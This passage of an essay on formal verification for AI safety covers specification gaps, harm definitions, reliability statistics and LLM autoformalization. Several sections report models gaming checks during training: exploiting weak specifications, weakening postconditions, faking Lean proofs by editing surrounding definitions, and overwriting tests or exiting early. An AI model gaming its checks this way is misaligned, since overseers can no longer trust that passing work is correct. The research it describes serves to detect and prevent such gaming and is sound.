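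Suppose a specification misses one in 50 of the mistakes a programmer might make. If the programmer makes ten independent mistakes, there is about an 18% chance that at least one gets through. This assumes that the programmer is trying to write a correct program and that the mistakes don't depend on what the specification would catch.

An optimizer breaks this assumption. Suppose that an AI system generates programs at random, and that one in 100,000 does the job and passes verification, while one in 1,000 passes only by exploiting a gap in the specification. About 99% of the programs that pass then don't do the job. If developers train the system to produce more programs like these, it will mostly learn to exploit the gap.

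Even a random search can find gaps in a specification. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disabled random bits of IronFleet's code to look for changes that would still pass verification. Once they had specified which three functions to alter, the tool took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find the changes that disabled the handling of duplicates.

Reinforcement learning is a much better search, in which a model tries many answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Tan's (2026) thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes training a model to write programs together with their proofs in the language Dafny, with rewards decided by a verifier. The share of the available reward that the model earned rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the model was exploiting weak specifications instead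 of writing the intended programs, which he called "specification hacking". After he removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its answers, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the tasks and training differed, the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the earlier success came from exploiting weak specifications.

A model may also tamper with the specification. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, describe how a model could weaken the postcondition, strengthen the precondition to exclude difficult inputs, or tell the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. They therefore designed a reward that makes cheating pointless:

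| What the model submits | Reward |
|---|---|
| A complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| An honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| A complete proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

Trained this way, their models did much better on tasks they had not seen. On one set, based on real repairs to Python projects, the share they solved with a complete proof rose from 56.3% to 100%. But the proofs concerned a simplified model of each repair. When the AI also had to repair the project itself, its repair passed the project's hidden tests in 72.5% of cases. These figures come from different versions of the task, but they suggest that a proof about a simplified model can miss many errors in the real program. The audit also can't detect a weakness that was already in the original specification,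 which was the problem Tan found.

Models also exploit the software around a proof checker. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes training a model to write proofs in Lean. The developers checked that the proof compiled and that the theorem was unchanged, but they let the model edit the definitions and commands around it. The model learned to produce fake proofs that passed both checks. After the developers added a tool to detect such tricks, the model produced more valid proofs.

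Models have also exploited tests. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites 2025 reports, by METR and by Baker and colleagues, of models that overwrote tests or ended a program early to get a passing score. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites other research that found coding agents often exploit the tests when given impossible tasks. Passing an impossible task is clear evidence of cheating because an agent can't pass it any other way.

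This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, according to a table. Every digit is a 1 or a 2, so there are 4,096 possible answers, only one of which is right. But the verifier checks only the last pair, so 1,023 wrong answers earn the same full reward as the right one, and some of them may be easier to learn.

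ARIA's first design would have faced the same pressure, because a rejected controller goes back for more training. The gaps it used would depend on what else its developers rewarded. A controller also rewarded for making money would not disconnect every customer, because it would lose all its income, but it might disconnect a village that costs more to supply than it pays.

### What a proof leaves open to an optimizer

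Proponents of formal methods can reasonably reply that a proof covers every behaviour the model allows, so an optimizer can exploit only what the specification and the model leave out. If a sorting program were checked only with a thousand tests, the optimizer could also memorize the answers and fail on every other list.

The bugs in Lean show that an optimizer could exploit the checker too. So far they show that people can find such bugs with AI's help, but not that models find them unprompted. Kumar's disproof was a deliberate demonstration, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that everyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see that it was cheating. The post also describes a $256 bet between its two writers on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result will get past comparator and then fool experts for at least 48 hours. Both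 expect AI to find more bugs in Lean, but they disagree about whether experts would notice in time.

The reply is strongest where people can find the gaps and close them. Tan did this by removing the vulnerable tasks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes attacking a verifier with a fuzzer before training, so that developers find the loopholes before the model does. Each exploit people notice also shows which clause was missing. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that reward hacking is inevitable if training continues long enough, because every verifier only approximates what people want. This seems too strong for sorting, where two conditions capture everything people want from the output.

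How much protection a proof that a system meets its specification gives depends on how much the specification leaves out. For a sorting function, the omissions are things like running time and memory use, and an engineer can list them. For an agent that writes a company's emails, the omissions include whether the emails are true, so an agent rewarded for sales could mislead customers and still supply a valid proof with every email.

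## Whether a safety specification can be checked against what people want

No algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what a program's user wants, because users express what they want informally, as Lahiri (2024) notes in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*. Programmers still catch many faulty specifications by running them on examples, proving consequences they expect, injecting faults, asking experts to read them, and correcting them after use. Each method depends on conditions, such as a known right answer or failures that people can tolerate, that don't always hold for an AI safety specification.

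### Checks before use

Programmers test a specification on examples by pairing an input with a possible output and checking whether the specification accepts the pair. A specification of sorting should accept [1, 2] as the output for [2, 1] and reject [1, 1]. A computer can generate thousands of such tests. *Proofs and Intuitions* (Feng and Sergey, 2026) reports that automatically generated tests helped show that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code were too weak.

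Examples can be used to check a sorting specification because everyone agrees on how to sort two numbers. For the electricity grid, an example might describe a whole year, including how much power each line carried and who went without. Nearly everyone would reject a year in which 10,000 people had no electricity, although the 99% rule permits it. But people would disagree about whether the controller should raise prices tenfold in a cold week to avoid a blackout, so the engineers would have no right answer to check the specification against. Someone also has to write each example in the terms of the world model. Anyone who tries to write an example in which a technician has an accident will discover that the model doesn't include technicians, but they have to think of technicians first.

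Proving expected consequences requires less agreement. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues recommend writing small proofs about what a specification should imply for particular values or ranges. Engineers could try to prove that any controller that meets the grid specification keeps every hospital supplied. The proof would fail because the 99% rule allows the controller to cut off a hospital. Engineers can check an AI safety specification in the same way, as long as people agree on a few consequences it should have. But Goldweber and colleagues point out that a proof can fail either because the specification is wrong or because the prover needs more help.

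Programmers can test a specification by injecting faults into a working program and running the verifier again. If the faulty program still passes, the specification may be too weak. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) present a tool that makes small changes to programs in the language Dafny, such as deleting a statement or replacing "<" with "≤". They tried it on 794 programs, examined 284 of the altered versions that still passed, and found five weak specifications. They had to check these versions by hand because some changes are harmless. For instance, a loop that counts up to ten usually behaves the same whether it stops when the counter equals ten or when it is at least ten.

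Goldweber and colleagues test a specification by making it stricter. If the program still meets the stricter version, the original must have permitted some behaviour that the program never shows. The developer then has to decide whether that behaviour should be permitted. Using this and their other methods, they found ten specification bugs across six verified systems.

Both techniques would work on the grid. Engineers could make the controller ignore one village and check whether it still passes, or add a rule that nobody loses power for more than a day and check whether the proof still holds. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) applies a similar test to formal versions of eligibility rules, checking whether the specification distinguishes the rules from slightly altered ones. Eligibility is an easier case because a written rule already states who qualifies. For an agent that writes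 emails, a natural fault to inject is a false statement to a customer, but a verifier would need a world model to reject it.

Developers of verified systems often rely on experts to review the specification, which must be short and clear enough for people to read. But experts miss errors. In January 2022, the company Notional Finance found a flaw that allowed double spending in a verified smart contract (a program that handles money on a blockchain) that was already in use. According to Goldweber and colleagues, part of the specification was vacuous, and nobody had noticed this by reading it.

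A world model for a power grid would be far longer, and its reviewers would have to understand electricity, formal logic and the people who use the grid. In the 2026 version of Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs. She wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so they don't have to find these by reading formulas. Language models may also do some of the reviewing.

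### Correction after use

Programmers find many of the remaining faults when someone uses the program and complains. This works only if people notice the failure, can trace it to a cause and can tolerate the harm. A sorting function that loses duplicates in a music library meets all three conditions. A false email to a customer may go unnoticed, and a national blackout is too harmful to serve as a test.

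Even where failures are tolerable, this method has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures from tests of a command and control system in which developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

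Gaps in a safety specification probably follow a similar pattern, with the common ones appearing early. A repair can also introduce a new fault. For example, the first attempt to close the grid's blackout loophole made the specification impossible to meet.

### How long it takes to rule out rare harm

Another way to check a specification is to run a system that meets it and count how often people come to harm. Suppose that the system has harmed nobody in n trials. If each trial independently causes harm with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is

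(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, that happens when np is about 3, so

p ≤ 3/n

The bound for a self-driving car after a million miles without an intervention comes from this formula.

In civil aviation, a common requirement for critical equipment is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. To support that figure, engineers would need 3 × 10⁹ hours of operation without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with a single copy of the system or 34 years with a fleet of 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even a system that meets the requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

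In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out a case ten times stricter, with a failure probability of one in 10⁹ per ten-hour mission, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testers would expect to wait 10¹⁰ hours for the first failure, which is more than a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once.

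Littlewood and Strigini also approach the problem by asking what an observer should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. If the observer knew nothing beforehand, the probability of another t hours without a failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A thousand hours of testing therefore gives only even odds of surviving another thousand. For even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours, the observer must already have seen 10⁹ hours. Someone who runs a thousand-hour test and then claims a median time to failure of a million hours is relying almost entirely on what they believed before the test.

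Not every AI system needs to meet the standards of aviation. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk. Showing that a system meets a limit of one serious harm in 10,000 hours takes only 30,000 hours without one, which 100 copies could complete in under two weeks. Showing that a system is safe enough is hardest for catastrophes, which many advocates of guaranteed-safe AI most want to prevent.

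### Simulated trials and changed conditions

Faster computers have made longer tests possible. If the grid controller acts every five seconds, it makes about two trillion decisions in 3 × 10⁹ hours. At a thousandth of a second per decision, 1,000 computers could simulate them all in 25 days. The simulator is a world model, so its errors affect the result.

Somebody also has to decide whether anything in those hours counts as harm. If an engineer spent one minute on each simulated day, the task would take more than 1,000 person-years. A program could do it instead, but if it only checks the simulation against the safety specification, it can't reveal a harm that the specification omits. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that as simulation gets cheaper, doubts about the test equipment and about the "oracle", which decides whether each result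 is correct, come to matter more than the number of tests.

The effect of a fallible judge is easy to calculate. If the judge recognizes only a fraction s of harmful cases, the bound becomes

p ≤ 3/(sn)

If the judge misses half of the harms, the bound doubles. If the judge never detects some kind of harm, such as a customer's false belief, then s is zero for that harm and no number of trials can show how often it occurs.

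The estimate also holds only for the conditions of the test. Suppose the grid controller has run for 3 million hours without harm, which gives a bound of one in a million per hour, but a heatwave coincided with a broken power line in only 30 of those hours. The failure rate in such hours is known only to be below about 3/30, or 10%. If a warmer climate makes these conditions occur in one hour in 1,000, they alone could cause harm at a rate of one in 10,000 per hour, a hundred times the original bound.

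In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that tests of software in one environment couldn't predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure an environment's demands on software. An engineer can load a bridge with twice the expected weight, but no comparable scale exists for the requests people send to an AI agent. Updating the agent also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because the new version may fail where the old one didn't.

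A proof can replace much of this testing, but not the testing that provides evidence about the specification and the model. Littlewood and Strigini thought a possible mismatch between a formal description and reality was a more fundamental problem than errors in proofs. They thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but did not yet do so for any. The later searches for bugs in CompCert and in verified distributed systems suggest that proofs now do so for some problems, which involve compilers and network protocols rather than harm to people.

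### Two definitions of harm

A specification that limits the probability of harm has to define harm. On the counterfactual account, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. For AI systems the usual comparison is with doing nothing. Ammann, for example, suggests an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". If U(a) is how well a person fares when the system takes action a, and U(0) is how well they would have fared had it done nothing, then the action harms them when

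U(a) < U(0)

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a causal account instead. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse for them than a default, which is roughly what they were entitled to expect.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

On the causal account of harm, an action caused an outcome if a different action would have changed that outcome, with some of the other facts held as they really were. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake when a rebel group was about to attack the camp and would have killed everyone in it. On the counterfactual account the drone harmed nobody, because the refugees would have died anyway, but on the causal account it did harm them. The rebels did not kill the refugees, who were already dead. If we keep the fact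 that the rebels did not kill them and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths.

Most people would probably agree with the causal account here, but it is less convincing in another example. A self-driving car steers into the safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured him more severely. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the self-driving car didn't harm Bob, while the causal account implies that it did, because if we hold fixed that he never hit the stationary car, he would have been unhurt had he not hit the fence.

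Beckers and colleagues therefore add a category of strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse. Compared with doing nothing, the car did not strictly harm Bob. But Bob says that it should have alerted him, and that he would then have steered round the obstacle. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him compared with that alternative. Whether the car strictly harmed Bob depends on which alternatives the model includes, and a do-nothing baseline includes only doing nothing.

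*Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, defends a version of the counterfactual account that uses a default action as the baseline. They object that the causal account attributes harm too readily, since an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. They also find that strict harm is close to their own definition. Beckers and colleagues reply that if harm is defined relative to a default action, nobody who takes that action can do harm. Under this definition, a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction would not have harmed the patient.

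A safety specification might count an outcome as harm only if it is worse than what would have happened had the AI system done nothing. This baseline fails when people rely on the system. A hospital monitor that fails to raise an alarm has done nothing, so by this definition it has harmed nobody. If gas power stations close because an AI system controls the grid so well, doing nothing would then cause a blackout. Almost anything the system does is better than a blackout, so the specification would permit almost anything.

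### Why nobody can observe the baseline

After a system acts, people can observe the outcome but not what would have happened if it had done nothing, such as whether Bob would have steered round the obstacle. Someone has to calculate that alternative from a causal model, so a claim about harm to a particular person depends on the model even after the event.

A randomized trial can measure an AI system's average effect, but not how many people the system harmed. Suppose that half of patients recover without the system's advice and 60% recover with it. The 40% who fail to recover with the advice might all have recovered without it, or none of them might have. The share of patients harmed could be anything from 0 to 40%, even though the advice helps on average. Enrolling more patients would make the averages more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

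Beckers and colleagues argue that people can't debate properly until they state the causal structure explicitly, but they don't claim that causal models settle such disputes. This is an advantage of formal specification even without a guarantee, because an engineer who has to write down the alternatives, the default and the causal links gives other people something definite to dispute.

### Specifying only the gravest outcomes

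Young doubts that anyone can specify harm completely. His argument from medicine is short: if people have not fully specified harm there after millennia of effort, it is hard to see how they could do so for an AI system in an open world. He supports it with information theory. Let O be whether something is really harmful and I what the specification captures. The entropy H(O) measures our uncertainty about O, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young states that for an ambiguous or context-dependent concept such as harm,

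I(O; I) < H(O)

The inequality holds only if the specification leaves some uncertainty about what is harmful, which is close to what Young wants to show. So the mathematics adds little to the observation about medicine. It also doesn't establish how large the gap is or which cases fall into it, since a specification that correctly classified every death but left some bruises undecided would satisfy the inequality.

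Medicine also gives some reason for optimism. Doctors have no complete definition of harm, but they agree that amputating the wrong leg is harmful, and a hospital can have strict rules against it. A report on dependable software from the US National Academies recommends separating the few crucial properties of a system from those that are only desirable. For an AI system, the crucial properties might be that it doesn't cause many deaths, a national blackout or the release of a dangerous virus. Young's own remedy is also partial. He proposes physical limits on an AI system's speed, force and reach, which hold whatever its software does.

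A short list of grave outcomes is much easier to validate by discussion than a full theory of harm. People who disagree about electricity prices can agree that a national blackout is bad. But the listed outcomes can still be hard to predict, and a verifier needs a world model to show that a series of emails will not end in many deaths. The gravest outcomes are also the most dangerous to learn about from experience, and ruling them out takes the most trials. The list would also leave an optimizer free to cause every lesser harm, so it can at best be one part of a safety case.

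### Whose acceptance counts

It hardly matters who approves the specification of a sorting function, because everyone wants the same output. With most commercial software, the customer approves the specification. But a safety specification for a power grid controller affects people who never chose the controller, and they may disagree about how much risk is acceptable and for whom.

Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute over an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do overall. The system misses a tumour that surgeons could have removed, and the patient dies. The family says a human would have found it. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that the family should compare the outcome only with others possible under that policy. Even if they agree on every fact, they disagree about the default, meaning the outcome with which to compare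 the death, so further testing won't settle the dispute.

Littlewood and Strigini argue from statistics that when nobody can demonstrate the required level of safety before use, people could set a less demanding requirement, at least at first. They think this should be a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and that people should not stretch the technical evidence to fit the original requirement. By 2011 they had found that some requirements were becoming stricter, though the ability to check them had not improved to match.

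According to Ammann, a specification reflects choices about acceptable risk and about trade-offs between competing preferences, and those choices should be legitimate in the eyes of the people they affect. One strand of ARIA's programme aims to find ways for diverse groups to deliberate over risks and safety specifications. It also aims to find bargaining methods that combine their preferences, including when information about those preferences is incomplete. The thesis doesn't report any results.

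A well-known bargaining method, due to the mathematician John Nash, shows what such a method can and can't settle. It chooses the agreement that maximizes the product of what each side gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose that a city and a village are negotiating over a new grid controller. Each hour of blackout in the village saves the city one unit of money and costs the villagers one unit of welfare. Without an agreement the old controller stays, which gives the village 10 hours of blackout a year and saves the city nothing. If they agree on x hours, the product is

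x(10 − x)

The product is largest at 5 hours. But if the old controller would have caused only 6 hours of blackout, the product is x(6 − x), which is largest at 3 hours. So the two sides would have to agree on what would happen without the new controller, which is again a baseline that nobody will observe if they install it. The method also doesn't determine whether people in the next valley, who share the same power line, should be included.

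People can also accept a specification without realizing what it permits. A limit of one death per million customers per year may sound strict until someone explains that it allows 30 deaths a year among 30 million customers. Ammann's proposed tools for showing reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions could therefore be as useful to the people a specification affects as to the engineers who write it.

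## What language models change by writing specifications

Until recently, anyone who wanted a formal specification had to write it themselves or find someone who could. A language model can now draft one from an English sentence in seconds, so more people can propose specifications and compare them. But a draft can be grammatical and still mean something different from the English sentence.

### Two readings of one sentence

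Suppose that a regulator sets this rule for the grid controller: "No customer is without power for more than two hours a day." To autoformalize the rule, a language model has to do four things:

1. Choose the terms. It might let off(i, t) be 1 if customer i has no power in minute t, and 0 otherwise.
2. Decide how the terms fit together. "No customer" becomes a statement about every customer, and "two hours" becomes 120 minutes.
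3. Write the result in a formal language such as Lean.
4. Run a syntax check, which rejects things like a missing bracket or a formula that adds a customer to a time.

Step 2 has more than one possible result. The model could limit the total for each day:

for every customer i and every day d, the sum of off(i, t) over all minutes t in d is at most 120

Or it could limit the length of each outage:

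for every customer i and every minute t, off(i, u) = 0 for some minute u from t to t + 120

Both formulas pass the syntax check. Under the second, the controller can repeatedly cut off a village's power for two hours and restore it for one minute, which would leave the villagers without power for more than 23 hours and 45 minutes of every day. The first formula has a smaller problem, which is that it permits a four-hour outage from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. because only two of those hours fall on each day. Only the regulator knows which reading is right, and nothing in step 4 suggests that anyone needs to ask the regulator.

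### Formalizing intent a little at a time

Programmers' requests are often just as ambiguous. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a user who asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], without any number that was repeated. A language model will typically write code for the first. For a user who meant the second, Lahiri suggests a postcondition with two parts:

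- Every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input.
- Every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the output.

The postcondition rules out [1, 2, 3, 4], because 2 occurs twice in the input. But it allows [1, 1, 3, 4], so a function meant to remove duplicates could add some and still satisfy it. The postcondition settles which of the two readings the user meant, but it would need another clause before anyone relied on it for more than that.

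Settling one ambiguity at a time is close to what Lahiri recommends. He distinguishes autoformalization, whose goal is to translate a complete text with full fidelity, from "intent formalization", which starts from a request that is usually incomplete. How much to formalize depends on how reliable the program needs to be. Tests, such as "[1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 3, 4]", take the least effort. Conditions that the program checks each time it runs take more, and conditions that a verifier proves for all inputs take more still. The most demanding option is a specification so complete that a tool can generate the program from it. One such tool has produced verified code for reading 20 standard network formats.

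Only the user can say whether a specification is right, so Lahiri wants to learn as much as possible from each question to the user. TiCoder, a system he helped develop, uses a language model to generate several versions of a program and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, the question might be whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. Answering "no" rules out every version that keeps duplicates.

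In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, up from 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method doesn't require users to read any logic. With a similar tool, the regulator could look at a day on which a village gets one minute of power every two hours, and say whether the rule is meant to allow it.

### How often the drafts are faithful

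*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) tested a related approach on 541 statements about Java programs. One statement is, roughly, that an element inserted at a valid position in a list ends up at that position. A list of three elements has positions 0, 1 and 2, but a program can also insert an element at position 3, the end. One candidate formula required the position to be less than the length of the list, so it left out insertions at the end. Another crashed when the inserted element was null, a value that means "nothing".

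The tool Monty prompts a language model for five candidate formulas. It tests each against the code and translates it back into English, so that a model can compare it with the original statement clause by clause. Monty then keeps the best candidate that holds for the code and the best that doesn't. If both seem faithful to the original statement, it finds a case where they differ and asks the user about it.

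On the main set of 416 statements, the first formula from the open model GPT-oss was right 85.3% of the time. When Monty returned a formula, it was right 92.8% of the time. For a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder, the figure rose from 75.0% to 91.6%. Stronger models had less room to improve. On 96 of the statements, Claude Opus 4.8's first formula was right 90.6% of the time, and Monty raised this only to 92.6%.

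The results were worse for statements that were deliberately false of the code. GPT-oss got 54.5% of these right at its first attempt, and Monty got 61.3% right. Liu and colleagues think language models tend to write statements that look true of the program. This is a serious weakness in a specification writer, because a specification is most useful when the program violates it. The experiments also don't show how well people would answer Monty's questions, because the "user" was a program that already had the right formula.

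In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a harder task, in which the language model also sees code that may be wrong. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them faulty. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each read the contest problem and a program, then wrote a specification that a verifier could check the program against. A faulty program should fail verification if the specification is faithful.

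Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. GPT-5.5 produced grammatical specifications far more often than the others (81% of the time, compared with 54% and 57%) but was barely better at capturing the requirement. The true figures may be higher, because the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning and gave no credit for specifications their tests couldn't classify, which made up 42% of GPT-5.5's grammatical ones.

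Across the three models, 185 specifications let a faulty program pass. Of these, 74 were too weak to expose the fault, like the sorting specification that the empty list satisfies. In the other 111 cases, the model had written the specification to match the program's faulty behaviour. Weak specifications have always been a problem in program verification. Specifications that contain the program's mistake are a bigger risk when a language model can derive them from the code in seconds.

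For example, one contest problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond-shaped pattern, which starts as a single cell and grows by adding every neighbouring cell, giving 1, 5, 13 and so on. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only this program, it specified that the result must equal the same formula, and the verifier proved this immediately. The proof shows only that the program returns the formula copied from it. If the program had contained 2n(n − 1) + 2, copying that would have led to an equally easy proof of a wrong answer. When GPT-5.5 also saw the problem, it specified how the pattern grows, which is closer to the requirement, but the verifier couldn't complete the proof.

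The same thing happened across the correct programs, where the verifier proved 22.7% of the specifications that models wrote from the code alone and 18.5% of those they wrote from both the code and the problem. Someone who judged the two methods by how many proofs succeed would therefore choose the one that copies the code.

One remedy is to hide the code, but then the models can't describe its loops well enough for a proof. When they saw only the problem and the function's inputs and outputs, the verifier proved 9.3% of their specifications. Wang and colleagues also tried having the model write down the expected behaviour from the problem alone before it saw the code. On its own, this raised the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts. Adding several rounds of repair, guided by the verifier, raised it to 799. But GPT-5.5 did best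 after the first round and then got worse, perhaps because the verifier's feedback pushed its specifications towards the faulty code.

For now, language models may be better at finding faulty code by reasoning in ordinary language than by writing formal specifications. When GPT-5.5 reasoned this way about whether 557 of the programs met their requirements, its accuracy, averaged over correct and faulty programs, was 91%. With the best formal method, accuracy was 31%, largely because the method rejected correct programs when their specifications were invalid or unprovable. Informal reasoning provides no proof, but a proof is of little use if the specification is wrong.

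### Checking a rule and guessing it

Writing a specification involves finding out what rule the program should follow, and using it involves checking the program against that rule. In Anthropic's test on 21 known logic bugs, described earlier, Claude found nearly all of them when it knew which rule the code broke, but at most 11 when it had to guess the rule.

According to Help Net Security, the bugs came from four widely used libraries, including the database SQLite and an image decoder. To get credit for a bug, the model had to supply an input that made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently.

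Newer models guess rules much better than older ones. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, since the latest models could recall most of the bugs that were public by 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recognized, the same three models found 0, 1 and 5, so memory does not explain all of the improvement. The researchers still consider it a challenge to form a hypothesis from the source code alone.

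Guessed rules can be useful even when many of them are wrong. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that reads Python code and its documentation, infers properties the code should have, and generates inputs to look for violations. A violation means that either the code has a bug or the guess was wrong, and a programmer can usually tell which in a few minutes.

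A wrong guess in a safety specification is more dangerous if the system satisfies it, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a counterexample to look at. In their study of open-source libraries, Anthropic and Theorem avoided guessing by taking their rules from fuzz tests that people had already written.

### Translating a specification back into English

One way to catch an unfaithful specification is to translate it back into English. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models for this. The first gets only the formal statement and explains it in English. The second compares that explanation with the original requirement and judges whether they guarantee the same thing. The first model isn't given the requirement because reading "sort a list" would bias it toward interpreting the formal statement as a description of sorting.

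In one example, the requirement is to remove the first element of an array, but the formal statement keeps every element except the last. The first model generated an explanation of what the statement does, and the second detected that this explanation did not match the requirement.

Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. The pairs in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq come from mathematics competitions, and those in Dafny describe small programs. Some pairs are unfaithful, meaning that the requirement and the formal statement don't match, for example because a number has changed. In about a third of the pairs, the formal statement has been reworded without changing its meaning, such as by adding a double negation, so a model can't score well just by detecting edits. All 182 unfaithful Dafny pairs pass verification.

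The table gives the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that the method accepted and the percentage of unfaithful pairs that it rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in each case.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares the requirement with the formal statement | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
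| Translation back into English, then comparison | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

Translating back was better on average, but mostly because it accepted more of the faithful pairs. In Lean, it caught 88.4% of the unfaithful pairs, while the single model with the list caught 95.9%. A missed error in a safety specification is usually worse than a false alarm, so the simpler method might be the better choice in Lean.

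The advantage may also disappear as models improve. When Gemini 3.7 Flash was the judge, the single model with the list scored within a point of a version of the method that also showed the judge the formal statement. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Mathesis*, in which translating back did considerably worse than direct comparison.

These error rates would make the method a useful filter for people who review specifications. Suppose a safety specification has 300 clauses, 30 of which are unfaithful. At the rates for Dafny, the method would catch about 28 of these and raise about 22 false alarms. Reviewers could then concentrate on about 50 clauses instead of 300, but they would miss about two errors. They could miss more in practice, because every statement in the benchmark is short enough to read in one go, whereas the meaning of a clause in a world model may depend on definitions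 hundreds of lines away.

The method also compares the specification only with the written requirement. If the regulator forgot to include hospitals, the specification will omit them too, and the two will match.

### Why mathematics is the favourable case

Language models have had some of their greatest successes with formal proof in mathematics. Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days, but the theorem itself is short. If n is a whole number greater than 2, there are no positive whole numbers a, b and c for which

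aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

A mathematician who knows Lean can check in a few minutes that the formal statement means this, however long the proof is. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous conjecture in mathematics, is also short to state. It states that all the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero have real part ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. Lean's mathematical library already defines the zeta function, so the formal statement takes only a few lines.

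These statements can be short because they rely on shared definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, relies on a definition of "whole number". The theorem would be false for the 64-bit numbers that computers use, which wrap round to zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 3 and a, b and c are all 2²², each cube is 2⁶⁶, which wraps round to zero, and 0 + 0 = 0. Nobody needs to worry that Lean's definition has this flaw, because thousands of other theorems use it and many would fail if it were wrong.

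A translation into Lean can still change the meaning of a theorem, for example by overlooking that subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. People can also formalize the same sentence in quite different ways. The benchmark for claimcheck includes competition problems that people had formalized independently in Lean and Isabelle, and in 63% of them the two versions contain different numbers of numerals. But mathematicians usually agree about what the English sentence means, so they can settle whether a translation is right. Metz similarly contrasts software with mathematics, whose rules have been well established for centuries.

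Mathematics also needs no environment assumptions. In September 2026, as Metz reports, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for the flow of fluids. A correct proof settles the question about the equations for good, but people can learn whether the equations describe the water in a particular pipe only by measuring the water. An engineer who wants to guarantee that the pipe won't burst needs both answers.

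### What a library for the physical world would need

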